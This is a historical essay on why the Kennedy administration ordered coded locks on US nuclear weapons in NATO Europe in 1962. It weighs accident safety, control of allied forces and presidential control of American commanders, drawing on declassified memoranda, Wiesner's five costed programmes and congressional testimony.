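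Stern also worried about what people would do after an accident. The headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, was near Omaha, and another bomber base was forty miles away. If a weapon went off by accident beside the headquarters, a loyal pilot on alert at the other base might see the mushroom cloud, conclude that war had begun, and launch an unauthorised attack. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* discussed a related risk, that an enemy might set off one weapon and make it look like an American accident. On this view, a lock that prevented accidents would also remove one cause of unauthorised use.

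Wiesner therefore heard the accident case at length fifteen months before he wrote his memorandum on the locks for Kennedy. But at the same meeting he turned the conversation to allied aircraft, pointing out that an allied force could simply take off with the bombs on its alert F-84s. Stern said that the "interlock-permissive link", an early name for the lock, had grown out of concern about command and control in the United States. The meeting shows that accidents were part of the argument from the start, but not that they were what persuaded Wiesner.

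### Stern's proposal and Pender's objection

Stern set out his case in a memorandum to Gilpatric on 22 March 1961. That July, John Pender, a State Department lawyer, analysed it in *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) for the department's legal adviser.

According to Pender, Stern acknowledged that no warhead had yet detonated by accident. But he thought there was still a "finite probability" that one would, despite all the safety devices in use. He proposed a mechanical or electronic interlock that would keep the weapon untriggered until someone with the key released it. He believed this would reduce the danger of an accident and might eliminate it.

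Pender agreed that accidents mattered, for diplomatic reasons. During negotiations over weapons in Italy, the Italians had repeatedly asked about safety and looked to the American embassy for reassurance. One accidental detonation could end the programme of stockpiling warheads with allies. It could also start a war, if a local commander mistook it for an attack and launched his weapons before he lost them. The Italian case is hard to square with the view that the locks were only a restraint on allies, because here an ally was worried about American bombs and would have benefited from safer ones.

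Pender disagreed with Stern's speculation that the interlock would help to meet the legal requirement of American custody, arguing that custody was different from control. Custody meant that Americans physically guarded a weapon and kept others from getting at it, while control meant preventing its unauthorised use. An interlock would help with control, but an allied army could still seize a locked bomb. The device might therefore do nothing to resolve the dispute with the Joint Committee.

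At least one government lawyer doubted that the locks would satisfy the committee's legal complaint. This weakens one argument for the allied-control reading, that Washington wanted the locks because they would satisfy that complaint. The committee had asked for the locks anyway, so its members must have thought them useful for something besides complying with the law.

In the same passage, though, Pender conceded that the lock would probably remove the main motive for seizing a weapon, since the thieves couldn't fire it. This supports the allied-control reading, as does his order of priorities. Because Stern had said the electronic version was some years away, Pender considered what a mechanical lock could do at once. He first mentioned the danger of allied forces seizing and firing the weapons, and then safety.

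### What "safety" covered

In October 1961 the laboratories issued another joint report, Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*. Stevens, who finished the drafting, later called it their second "manifesto" on the subject. The title suggests that the report strongly supports the safety reading. Its appendix lists the accidents that Sandia knew of, most of which involved American aircraft that crashed, caught fire or dropped a bomb by mistake. In one, a B-36 crewman touched an exposed release cable, the bomb fell, and its conventional explosive went off.

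Sandia's engineers divided the "nuclear safety hazards" into four groups:

- Equipment might fail by itself. They thought this extremely unlikely compared with the other dangers.
- Fire, shock or stray radio energy might make it fail. This risk was fairly small, but nobody could call it negligible.
- Someone might make a mistake, such as connecting the wrong cable.
- Someone might detonate a weapon deliberately without authority.

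The engineers recommended coded locks under the last heading, which included not only psychotics but also enemy saboteurs, crews who acted on bad information or misread a nearby accident, and the "take-over" of weapons held with non-American forces. They wrote that their proposals for this group were aimed "primarily at deliberate actions" but would also work against accidental ones, so the people who knew the hardware best saw preventing accidents as a side benefit of the lock.

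They wanted the government to seriously consider coded locks for all weapons on alert and all weapons deployed with non-American forces. Locking every weapon on alert fits a fear of accidents and madmen, who could turn up in any unit, while locking those deployed with non-American forces fits a fear of allies. They mentioned allies even when discussing honest mistakes. They thought language barriers might cause misunderstandings in training, and that foreign crews might react to an emergency in ways no American would expect.

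The Pentagon had counted deliberate launch without orders among its safety problems since at least June 1960, when a directive set a standard against it. Stevens says this standard surely dealt with Iklé's principal concern. If so, Iklé was thinking mainly about an airman setting off a bomb on purpose, and the RAND report tells us less about accidents than its title suggests.

The safety reading therefore contains two claims. The claim about accidents depends on Wilkes's switch, the Mark 7 wire and Stern's first argument. The claim about madmen depends on Iklé and on Sandia's last group of hazards. This second claim is actually about use control, because the lock stops a madman the same way it stops an allied pilot or an American colonel.

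By 1961 the military was also already using a cheaper defence against a lone madman, the two-man rule behind the no-lone zones. The best reply is that the rule fails in single-seat aircraft such as the F-84 and the F-104G, because nobody is beside the pilot to object once he has taken off. Sandia's engineers saw a similar problem and suggested that a coded lock might restore the intent of the two-man rule in a weapon system that one man operated. But many American fighters also had a single seat, so this argument gives no special reason to worry about allied pilots, and anyone who accepts it should expect locks on the weapons that both American and allied pilots carried.

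The timing is harder to explain if the locks were meant for safety. Iklé recommended coded locks in 1958. Over the next two years, to guard against accidents and madmen, the government adopted sensing switches, tighter rules on access, and a second switch in the cockpit of its bombers so that one man could not release a bomb alone. The coded lock reached the White House only after members of Congress had toured allied bases and seen American bombs on allied aircraft. Something other than concern about allies may partly explain this timing, because Wilkes's switch was still in development in 1960 and the Goldsboro accident happened within weeks of the tour. But the fear of accidents had been there all along, and the attention to allied bases was new at the end of 1960.

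Stevens himself doesn't count the lock as a safety device, though he spent about three decades trying to prevent nuclear accidents and had every reason to claim it as one of his field's successes. He writes that the programme dealt from the start with controlling the use of weapons rather than protecting them from accidents, and that Sandia used separate hardware and departments for the two jobs. When he took over Sandia's work on weapon system safety in August 1961, Cotter and Smith were already moving the lock out of that field and telling few people about it, because the military was so sensitive about the subject.

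## The case that the locks were meant to give the president control over American commanders too

Sandia treated the lock as a way to control use of a weapon by anyone, not just allied pilots. The White House order of 6 June 1962 covered weapons in NATO commands for "both non-U.S. and U.S. forces", so American units in Europe would also need a code. Kennedy's advisers had reasons to doubt their own officers as well as their allies, and on the presidential-control reading, the programme's purpose was to control American forces too.

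Some of these doubts came up when Stern briefed Acheson in February 1961. Stern mentioned the lock together with arrangements for "raising the threshold of command" in Strategic Air Command and the Atlantic Command, which presumably meant moving the decision to fire up to more senior officers. According to the State Department record, Wiesner concluded that the American military had been operating illegally and that Eisenhower had let civilians lose control of the dispersal of weapons. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist from RAND, suggested giving the host countries a code of their own, so that firing would take two codes, which would have restrained the Americans as much as their hosts.

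### Assertive and delegative control

The political scientist Peter Feaver, who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) on civilian control of American nuclear weapons, distinguishes two ways of running an arsenal. Under assertive control, officers can't use a weapon until civilians give them the means to fire it. Under delegative control, officers hold weapons that are ready to use, and the government trusts them to wait for orders.

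No government can fully centralize or fully delegate control of its nuclear weapons, because of what Feaver called the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always fire when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. According to War on the Rocks, they must always fire on such an order because deterrence is usually thought to depend on certain retaliation, even after a surprise attack. A lock whose code is kept in Washington protects well against a rash colonel. But if a Soviet missile destroys Washington before anyone sends the code, the lock also stops the colonel from firing when he is supposed to.

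Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones, which can make the other two harder to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) points out that some states may also change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, which affects the risk of unauthorised use.

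By this standard, the American weapons in Europe were mostly under delegative control in 1960. Rules required officers to wait for the president's order, but little in the hardware stopped them from using the weapons without it. The lock moved the weapons towards assertive control, but how far depended on who held the code.

### The authority Eisenhower gave in advance

In late 1959 Eisenhower approved secret instructions that let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him if an emergency left no time or way to ask. Officials called this predelegation. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces it to 1956, when Eisenhower gave air defence forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. The 1959 instructions went to the heads of Strategic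 Air Command, the Atlantic Command and the European Command, among others.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* is a censored version of the Joint Chiefs' instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command. He could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against attack from the sea, to defend American forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese attack, and to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. His authority lasted only until he could reach the president or someone acting for the president. He also had to make sure nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

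These conditions were looser than they sound. Burr (2001), who edited a later release of the documents, notes that the instructions did not clearly distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and infantry, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons on his own authority.

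Eisenhower knew the risk and tightened the wording of several drafts. He said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In practice the authority may have spread further. Daniel Ellsberg reports in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day and had authorised the commanders below him to act if they lost contact with him.

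In January 1961, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. This warning is the best piece of evidence that the locks were also meant to give the president control over American commanders, because it was about American officers and came from one of Kennedy's closest advisers in his first weeks in office.

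But Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises, which weakens the case that the locks were meant to control American commanders too. If he had mainly wanted to stop his senior commanders from deciding for themselves, he could have begun by withdrawing their permission, which needed no new hardware. In January 1963 Robert McNamara told other officials that predelegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and President Johnson approved them.

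The grants were also hard to combine with locks. Feaver and Geers explain that predelegation is meant for when nobody can reach the president, so a commander who has it must also have everything he needs to give a valid order. He couldn't use his authority if he had to wait for a code from Washington. The government could keep both the grants and the locks only by giving those commanders the codes or another way to bypass the locks. The locks would then have restrained the captains and colonels below them but left the generals about as free as before.

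### Berlin and the units at the front

In 1961 there was serious reason to worry that a captain or colonel might fire nuclear weapons without the president's approval. Much of NATO's nuclear artillery was meant for use close to the front, where a conventional attack could reach it within hours, and an officer about to lose his weapons might fire them first.

The question came up at the White House two days after Stern's briefing. The U.S. Navy's *Debrief of President's Meeting with JCS on 23 Feb 1961* (1961) records someone, apparently Kennedy, asking what would happen if a conventional attack forced the Europeans back. "Would they not shoot their nuclear weapons?" He then asks, "Do we have positive control?" "They" most naturally means the Europeans, so the exchange fits the allied-control reading at least as well as the reading that includes American commanders. But earlier in the meeting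 Kennedy had asked what the president's own authority was and whether he should change the procedures, and those questions concern the whole chain of command.

The danger became more pressing that summer, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin, and East Germany began to build the wall. On 31 August Kennedy asked McNamara to have General Earle Partridge's task force on command and control urgently consider how to tighten control over nuclear weapons in NATO Europe during the crisis. McNamara forwarded a preliminary report on 7 October, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk summarised it for Kennedy in a memorandum, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* (National Security Archive).

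Partridge found the safeguards adequate against accidental detonation and against the seizure of weapons meant for American forces. He wanted better custodial procedures to protect weapons meant for allied units from seizure, which supports the allied-control reading. But he discussed the permissive link separately, under command and communications. There he reported that the commanders of American nuclear units in the field had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. He wrote that the link would make the controls against such unauthorised firing more effective, and he urged the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to give it priority.

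Rusk, too, treated the two matters separately. In the letter he drafted for Kennedy to send to McNamara, the president welcomed stronger American safeguards against unauthorised use by allied units and, as a separate item, faster work on the link. He hoped that both would take effect during the Berlin crisis. Rusk also explained that custodians would receive the combination only "at the moment firing was authorized". These custodians were Americans, who could have held the combination all along if the lock had been meant only for their allies.

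These papers show that eight months before Kennedy's order, the officials closest to the problem expected the lock to restrain American units, but not that it would have kept the decision with the president. The authority Partridge described came from General Norstad, the American commander in Europe, who was one of the officers with advance authority. If Norstad held the codes, a lieutenant with a nuclear howitzer would need his permission to fire it, but Norstad might still be able to give that permission without asking Kennedy.

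Norstad himself was worried about the front line, and had told Kennedy that he wanted to avoid giving nuclear weapons to units that might fire them to keep them from being destroyed or captured. At other times he had spoken of assigning the weapons to special units under the highest practicable command. Acheson had recommended studying both ideas, arguing that without effective safeguards a conventional battle might turn into nuclear war automatically, and the United States would lose the ability to use a few nuclear weapons selectively.

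The task force seems to have paid little attention to where the weapons were. Its preliminary report had one sentence on the subject, which approved Norstad's deployments. The task force added that sentence only after someone pointed out that the first draft had skipped one of Kennedy's main questions. Rusk suggested that Kennedy ask about the Davy Crockett, a small recoilless gun that fired a nuclear warhead and was useful only to front-line troops. The letter asked whether allied forces should receive such weapons before the link was available. Even when discussing battlefield pressure, which would fall on soldiers of any nationality, Rusk was most concerned about the allies.

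Partridge also feared that the Soviets might destroy the nuclear weapons before anyone could authorise their use under the existing procedures, because the headquarters and communications in Europe were so vulnerable. Adding a code would lengthen those procedures, so his support for the link depended on better communications. The president kept pressing the subject after the report. In January 1962, Bundy asked Rusk and McNamara to assess Norstad's answer to Kennedy's questions about command and control, according to the JFK Library's *National Security Action Memoranda [NSAM]: NSAM 122* (1962).

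### General Power

General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, had more destructive force at his disposal than any commander in Europe. According to Feaver and Geers, he told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. His predecessor, Curtis LeMay, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, and he did not mention waiting for an order.

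Writers on nuclear command often quote another general as saying, "I used to worry that General Power was not stable," but they disagree about which general said it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied nuclear accidents, quoted it from an officer who had commanded forces under Power, usually identified as General Horace Wade. Richard Rhodes then repeated it in a 1995 *New Yorker* article. LeMay, who reportedly called Power a sadist, is easily mistaken for the speaker, but he was Power's patron and had been his superior. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century*, LeMay calls Power "sort of an autocratic bastard" and also the best wing commander he had on Guam.

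The remark is an Air Force officer's recollection of his old chief. It shows that people inside Strategic Air Command had doubts about Power, but not that Kennedy or Wiesner shared them, or that the doubts had anything to do with the locks. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* offers better evidence of what civilians thought. It describes a briefing that William Kaufmann, a RAND analyst who later helped reshape Kennedy's defence strategy, gave to Power. When Kaufmann argued for sparing Soviet cities at the start of a war, Power answered that if two Americans and one Russian were left alive at the end, "we win". Kaufmann lost his patience, and Power walked out.

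Stern also brought up Power in the February briefing. He said the military expected bombers to attack even if the leadership in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk were destroyed before anyone could send the "Go" signal, because aircraft commanders would know "as loyal Americans" that a war was on. Stern said that Power, if he were perfectly frank, would call it very unlikely that an attack would catch the United States by surprise, since intelligence would have given warning. Censors have deleted what Stern expected Power to say next, and the document doesn't support assuming it was something like LeMay's threat.

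Power's best-known act of independence came too late to have influenced Kennedy's order. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he had orders to raise his forces' alert level, and he announced the change to them in an uncoded radio message. Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the crisis as an official, wrote that neither the president nor McNamara had authorised the broadcast. Kennedy was already wary of the military's assurances. History News Network reports that two days earlier, when Kennedy insisted on repeating the orders to the Jupiter sites, Bundy jokingly called him "a doubting master".

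### The forces left out of the order

Kennedy's order applied only to weapons in NATO commands. If American commanders had been the main worry, locks should have gone first to Power's bombers and the missiles based in the United States, which carried far more destructive power than the artillery in Germany and involved no ally. Those forces got locks later. The order also left out the Pacific, where, if Ellsberg is right, advance authority had spread furthest.

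One possible answer is that Strategic Air Command already had something similar. Stern told Acheson that the "Go" signal to airborne bombers included an item, which censors have deleted, that the crew had to apply to the weapon for it to work. He called this a fairly elementary measure and recommended it for NATO. A general was also in the air over Omaha at all times, ready to take command if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed. If Stern was right, control in Europe lagged behind control at Strategic Air Command. But the note-taker added that the device was "presumably" only on newer weapons, so the device can't explain why the order left out the whole force.

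The administration was also looking at the missiles at home while it worried about Europe. The contents list of the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) includes a memorandum from McNamara, dated 14 July 1961, on the "flexibility and safety" of the Minuteman, a new missile based in underground silos in the United States. A study from the same month had a six-page section on nuclear safety. It is unclear from the titles whether anyone was thinking about a crew firing without orders.

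The always/never dilemma may also explain why a president who cared about American obedience everywhere would have begun in Europe. The strategic forces had to be able to retaliate after a Soviet attack on Washington, and a lock that depended on a message from Washington put that at risk. A short-range rocket in Germany mattered less to deterrence, and the danger that its crew would fire too early was greater. But this defence holds only if we narrow the reading to a claim about field units near the front. It also doesn't explain why the halt of 1961 applied only to allied forces, since American units near the front were under the same pressure to fire before they were overrun.

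## What Kennedy chose in June 1962 among five options

Wiesner had drawn up five programmes for Kennedy, each with a price and a completion date. Three of them would have put locks only on allied weapons. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest programme, which covered both American and allied weapons. Together, his order and Wiesner's memorandum are the best single piece of evidence on motive, because they show the options he rejected as well as the one he chose. But Kennedy gave no reasons in the order, and his choice has more than one plausible explanation.

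### What Wiesner thought the locks could do

Kennedy had asked Wiesner about practicalities: how quickly the government could fit locks to the weapons it had sent overseas, and how much extra money the Atomic Energy Commission would need. Wiesner found that he couldn't answer without raising questions of policy. Should the locks go on every weapon, or only on the critical ones, with a quick reaction time, a high yield and a long range? Should they go on American weapons as well as allied ones, and on weapons in Britain as well as on the Continent? He thought this depended on what Kennedy wanted the locks to accomplish. In the White House memorandum he listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

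- To protect weapons against "an individual psychotic".
- To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
- To keep American or allied forces from using weapons without authority when tension was high or fighting had begun.
- To make weapons useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized them by force.

Accidents are not on the list, although Wiesner knew from Stern's briefing why they were a concern. He may have thought that locks would also help to prevent accidents, but he didn't give Kennedy this as a reason to buy them. That is a serious problem for the view that the locks were meant for safety. The only safety concern on the list is the fear of a madman, and Wiesner thought the government had already dealt with that danger "at least in part".

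Wiesner then explained that he had "not attempted to meet a specific objective" but had taken the best equipment available and assessed what it could do. He expected it to give "further and probably decisive" protection against psychotics, and he thought it would "certainly deter" unauthorised use in a crisis or battle by the forces holding the weapons. He did not judge the legal and political requirements because he considered them outside his review. The equipment could not fully protect against seizure. That would take a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet.

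So the locks Kennedy could buy in 1962 were good against a madman or a disobedient unit, but less good against an army that took the weapons and kept them, which was the danger that had alarmed the Joint Committee's staff in Turkey. Wiesner had just told Kennedy that the equipment wasn't ready for that danger, so it may not have been Kennedy's main concern. This evidence is limited, because a lock that delayed a hostile army for a few hours was still worth having, and Kennedy's order also told the Atomic Energy Commission to study more advanced devices urgently. But the emphasis had changed since April, when Kennedy had asked for links to increase custodial control over weapons for allied forces. Wiesner put "our own" forces before the allies when he wrote about who might fire without authority.

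He concluded that all five programmes were feasible at "relatively small cost", so Kennedy could choose purely on the basis of his policy objective. Kennedy ordered one of the programmes without stating his objective in the order.

### The five programmes

Each programme included the weapons in the previous one and added more. The costs are the Atomic Energy Commission's, and the last column shows how much it would have spent by the end of June 1963.

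| Programme | Weapons to be locked | Last lock installed | Total cost ($ million) | Spent in fiscal year 1963 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert, four aircraft per squadron | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
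| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | The same, plus American forces' weapons in NATO, except those for American aircraft and missiles based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| V (Kennedy's choice) | The same, plus American forces' weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

According to the figures in the White House memorandum, locking every weapon assigned to allied forces would have cost $10.2 million and taken until December 1963. Kennedy chose an option that would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. The extra $13.2 million, or 56 per cent of the total, and the extra eight months went on weapons that American forces would fire. The most expensive step, at $8.2 million, covered the weapons furthest from allied control, which were American weapons in Britain and on carriers.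 Allied pilots were not going to fly American bombs off American carriers, so locks on those bombs could hardly restrain anyone but Americans.

If the only aim was to control allies, more than half of the $13.2 million was wasted. But the sum was small for the American government, and only $2 million of it would be due in the first year, so a president didn't need a strong motive to approve it. The eight months matter even less, because they are the time it would take to reach the last weapon. Kennedy left the order of installation to a later schedule, so the allied weapons could still get locks first.

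The military drawback was greater. Wiesner pointed out that a locked weapon would not work if the combination failed to arrive. He thought this was manageable, since any headquarters that could send the order to fire could also send the combination, and one that couldn't send the order had no control anyway. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more worried. "We can be disarmed, in effect," he told the Joint Committee that September. He feared that a nuclear strike on a headquarters would leave American troops with weapons they couldn't use. Kennedy accepted this risk for his own army when he included American weapons, which suggests that he had a definite reason for including them.

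Even the broadest programme left out the Davy Crockett infantry gun. Wiesner had no device for it because it was so small and might be so far forward. Defense Department officials had hoped to lock it, but according to OpEdNews the locks were too heavy. The weapon that a frightened lieutenant was most likely to fire would therefore have no lock. This limited the presidential control Kennedy got, but it is little evidence of what he wanted, because the obstacle was technical.

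### Garwin's larger figure

In his memoir of Agnew, Garwin writes that the lock added $20,000 to the cost of each of 7,000 weapons in Europe, for a total of $140 million, six times Wiesner's estimate.

Some of the gap comes from the number of weapons. A headline in Unredacted's *7,00 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (2015), which is missing a zero, reports McNamara's announcement that the number had doubled in five years. The total was just over 5,900 in May 1965, so it can't have reached 7,000 until later, and five years before that it would have been about 3,500. Garwin probably used a mid-1960s number for a 1962 decision, unless he was counting weapons that Washington still planned to send.

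At 3,500 weapons his total falls to $70 million, still three times Wiesner's. The rest of the difference must be in the price per weapon, since Wiesner's $23.4 million works out to about $6,700 each. His programme was cheap partly because much of it was makeshift. The stopgap combination lock only covered the socket for a bomb's arming plug, and the plug would go into a safe that destroyed its contents if someone forced it open. For the Honest John, the Nike-Hercules and the eight-inch shell, the safe was the only protection. A better lock for each of these weapons would have to come later and cost more.

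Wiesner's estimate also covered only what the Atomic Energy Commission had to add to its budget. He left out research on advanced locks, which he understood the commission already had money for, and gave no figure for military communications. The work also took longer than he expected. In July 1964, a month before Wiesner's completion date, the Department of Defense (1964) sent Bundy a modified schedule with requirements running into 1966. Garwin's $140 million may be a fair guess at what the locks eventually cost, but his numbers are round and he wrote them down half a century later, so they can't establish that.

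Wiesner's figure is the relevant one for judging motive, because Kennedy had it when he chose. Garwin says that he and his colleagues worked out the larger sum only afterwards. The administration then asked Congress for $23.3 million, almost exactly what Wiesner had estimated for the broadest programme.

### Were the American locks a courtesy to the allies?

The National Security Archive's commentary, which OpEdNews reprinted, suggests that the narrowest programme lost out "perhaps because it was considered to be inequitable". The Archive does not develop the idea, but it could also explain why Kennedy chose the broadest programme. A German pilot who found locks on his squadron's bombs, but none on the American bombs at the next base, would have concluded that the Americans did not trust his country. If Kennedy needed the allies to accept locks, he might have put them on American weapons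 too, to avoid giving offence. The $13.2 million would then have been spent to win allied consent, and his choice would fit the allied-control reading.

Fairness can account for nearly every step down the table. Locking only the Jupiters and the alert aircraft would have singled out a few allies, with Italy and Turkey the most exposed. Exempting British aircraft and missiles in Britain would have favoured one ally over the rest. A programme for all allied weapons would have treated the allies equally but set them below the Americans. Adding American weapons on the Continent, but exempting American aircraft in Britain, would have given British crews locks that their American neighbours didn't have. The carriers are harder to explain. It is difficult to imagine an ally who would accept a lock on his own bombs only if the US Navy had them at sea. (Wiesner gave no separate price for the carriers,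 so we can't tell how much of the $8.2 million this leaves over.)

There is some evidence that the administration was thinking this way. In the order, Kennedy told McNamara to consult the secretary of state about the installation schedule because of the "political problems" of having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies. He evidently expected trouble over which forces got locks and when.

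Better evidence comes from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Meeting No. 87-2-40* (1962), the transcript of a closed session three months later, on 18 September, with Lemnitzer, who was about to replace Norstad as NATO's supreme commander. Holifield told him that Agnew had suggested the locks in case someone seized the weapons or there was a "Colonel's Revolt". But Holifield said the president's order went "a little bit further than we had anticipated" because it put locks on weapons aboard American ships and in purely American hands, where he thought they would only cause delay. The committee had wanted the locks used "specifically and in a discriminatory way".

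This was narrower than the committee's February 1961 recommendation of a link on all weapons in NATO Europe. Holifield may have changed his mind, or he may never have meant the recommendation to cover the fleet. Either way, by September 1962 Holifield, the locks' main sponsor in Congress, wanted them for controlling allies and didn't think this required locks on American weapons.

Holifield then complained about "uniformity". Officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department had been telling the committee that the United States had to follow a uniform principle in its nuclear plans. As an example, he cited Kennedy's decision to keep two-stage weapons off allied alert aircraft, which had led the United States to remove them from its own alert units as well. Several committee members had written to the president on 14 May, about three weeks before the order on locks, to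 object to this reasoning.

The example makes the fairness explanation much more credible. If Holifield was right, the administration had just restricted its allies and then imposed the same restriction on its own forces to be consistent, even though this meant giving up some of its most powerful bombs on alert. Fitting American bombs with a lock that American officers could open was a smaller sacrifice.

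But Holifield never quite said that uniformity was the reason for the American locks. His staff's notes for the meeting list locks and uniformity as separate topics, and he discussed both without connecting them. Most of his complaint was about treating allies alike: he didn't see why selling a submarine to Britain should mean selling one to Italy. That kind of uniformity would have led Kennedy to lock all allied weapons but no others. Holifield was also describing a view he opposed, and he conceded that the president's advisers probably didn't want absolute uniformity. The explanation most needs evidence that an ally objected to a lock, but there is none in the order, Wiesner's memorandum or this session.

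Lemnitzer didn't supply the missing evidence. He had helped draft the NATO treaty, and he told the committee that if uniformity were a main criterion, the alliance would have fifteen strategic air forces. He attributed the demand for equal treatment to a "me too" streak in human nature, which would have to be weathered. He agreed with Holifield about the locks. He said the Chiefs wanted to look carefully first at "preventing the misuse of a weapon by other nationals", and were worried about moving too fast, or at all, to lock weapons that no foreigner could reach. He had an obvious interest in this view, since it spared his own forces.

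So the people who most clearly wanted locks for controlling allies would have settled for less than Kennedy ordered. Somebody in the administration wanted the rest, either to spare the allies' feelings or because he also worried about American units. The second reason has more direct support, because both Partridge's task force and Wiesner expected the locks to restrain American units, and Wiesner said nothing about the allies' feelings. Kennedy probably didn't lock American weapons to keep outsiders from seizing them, since Partridge had found the safeguards against that adequate, according to the National Security Archive document on his report.

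The two motives could easily have operated together. An official who wanted to restrain American colonels and a diplomat who wanted the equal treatment that the allies liked could each have used the other's reason to support their own case.

### Who would hold the codes

The location of the codes would help distinguish the two motives. American custodians could have kept the combinations on the base if the locks on American weapons were only meant to reassure allies, but the combinations had to be somewhere else if Kennedy wanted to restrain American units. Wiesner had left open where the codes would be kept, and Kennedy didn't settle it in the order.

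The Pentagon's next steps suggest that the restraint was meant to be real. According to *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer, 1962), the Chiefs sent McNamara a possible installation schedule on 11 August. In response to Kennedy's wishes, McNamara had also ordered a study of the communications between every nuclear weapon site in Europe and the American headquarters there. The headquarters was to send unannounced dummy release messages at random through the normal chain of command and report what went wrong. The tests were needed because the Joint Committee had found a base on its tour that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

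A custodian who already had the combination would not need such a network to receive it. But the tests would have been useful with or without locks, because the order to fire had to travel the same route. The tests fit a plan to keep American captains and colonels from firing without permission from above. Because the route began at Norstad's headquarters, they don't show that the permission, or the code, had to come from Kennedy.

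### The documents that could settle it

The most useful record would be one from the eight days between Wiesner's memorandum and the order, in which Kennedy or someone close to him compares the programme for all allied weapons with the one he chose. If it exists, it is probably in box 336 of the National Security Files at the John F. Kennedy Library. The folder there on this order covers May 1962 to October 1963, and the National Security Archive's copy of the order came from that folder. A note from Bundy saying that the Germans or Italians would never accept locks that the Americans didn't have would largely restore the case for the allied-control reading. A note about American artillery units near the front would strongly support the presidential-control reading, at least for field commanders.

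Kennedy's reply to the committee's letter of 14 May, if he sent one, would show how the White House defended uniformity just before he chose. A hearing record would also be worth finding. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the Pentagon, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission would testify about the locks that same afternoon. Their witnesses would have had to explain to a sceptical committee why the government wanted $23.3 million for a programme that included American ships.

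## Whether the locks could prevent accidents, and which weapons received them

Until such testimony turns up, we can test the three readings against the history of the weapons instead of what officials wrote. If the government wanted the locks mainly to prevent accidents, we would expect them to have been some use in the accidents that happened, and the weapons with the most accidents to have received them early.

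An early lock interrupted the electrical path used to arm the weapon. Until someone entered the code, the lock either blocked the arming current or kept the plug that completed the circuit out of reach. Entering the code made the weapon as easy to set off as it would have been without a lock. A lock could therefore help prevent an accident only while it was locked, and only if the accident would otherwise have sent a current along that path.

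### Six cases

A lock might have mattered in a crash like the one at Goldsboro, where one switch prevented a detonation. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* cites a later analysis by Parker Jones of Sandia, who found that the aircraft's break-up and the fall had damaged or activated the bomb's three other safety mechanisms. A switch that senses a drop responds the same way to an accident as to an attack. Jones also noted that other bombs had flown with the last switch already armed, because of shorted wires or human error.

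A coded lock would have been a fifth obstacle. The crew had no order to attack, so they would have had no reason to enter a code, and the outcome would not have depended on one switch. But the early locks were not built to withstand a crash, so the fall might have broken the lock as well.

Crashes can also set off a bomb's conventional explosive. A lock can't prevent this, because impact or fire acts on the explosive directly, with no arming current for the lock to interrupt. In January 1966 a bomber collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, and the explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. Two years later another bomber crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland, and the explosive in its bombs also went off. Both accidents scattered plutonium. The main protection against a nuclear explosion in such accidents is the warhead's design, which Agnew's single-point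 tests had checked, but this protection had limits. According to Stevens, Los Alamos found in 1960 that when an aircraft carried certain bombs side by side, an explosion in one could affect its neighbours badly enough to raise fears of a nuclear detonation.

It is harder to judge whether a lock would prevent an accident in a fire. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, hit a concrete box and caught fire, and parts of the five weapons on board burned. Engineers had assumed that heat would turn a weapon into a dud by breaking soldered joints and causing short circuits. Between 1969 and 1972 Sandia tested this and found that the plastic around a circuit board chars and begins to conduct electricity, so current can flow where the circuit diagram shows no path. The laboratory had the government halt production of the warhead for the Walleye guided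 bomb and recall the handful already built. A lock is another switch exposed to the same heat, so it might hold or current might bypass it, and nobody could have known which in advance.

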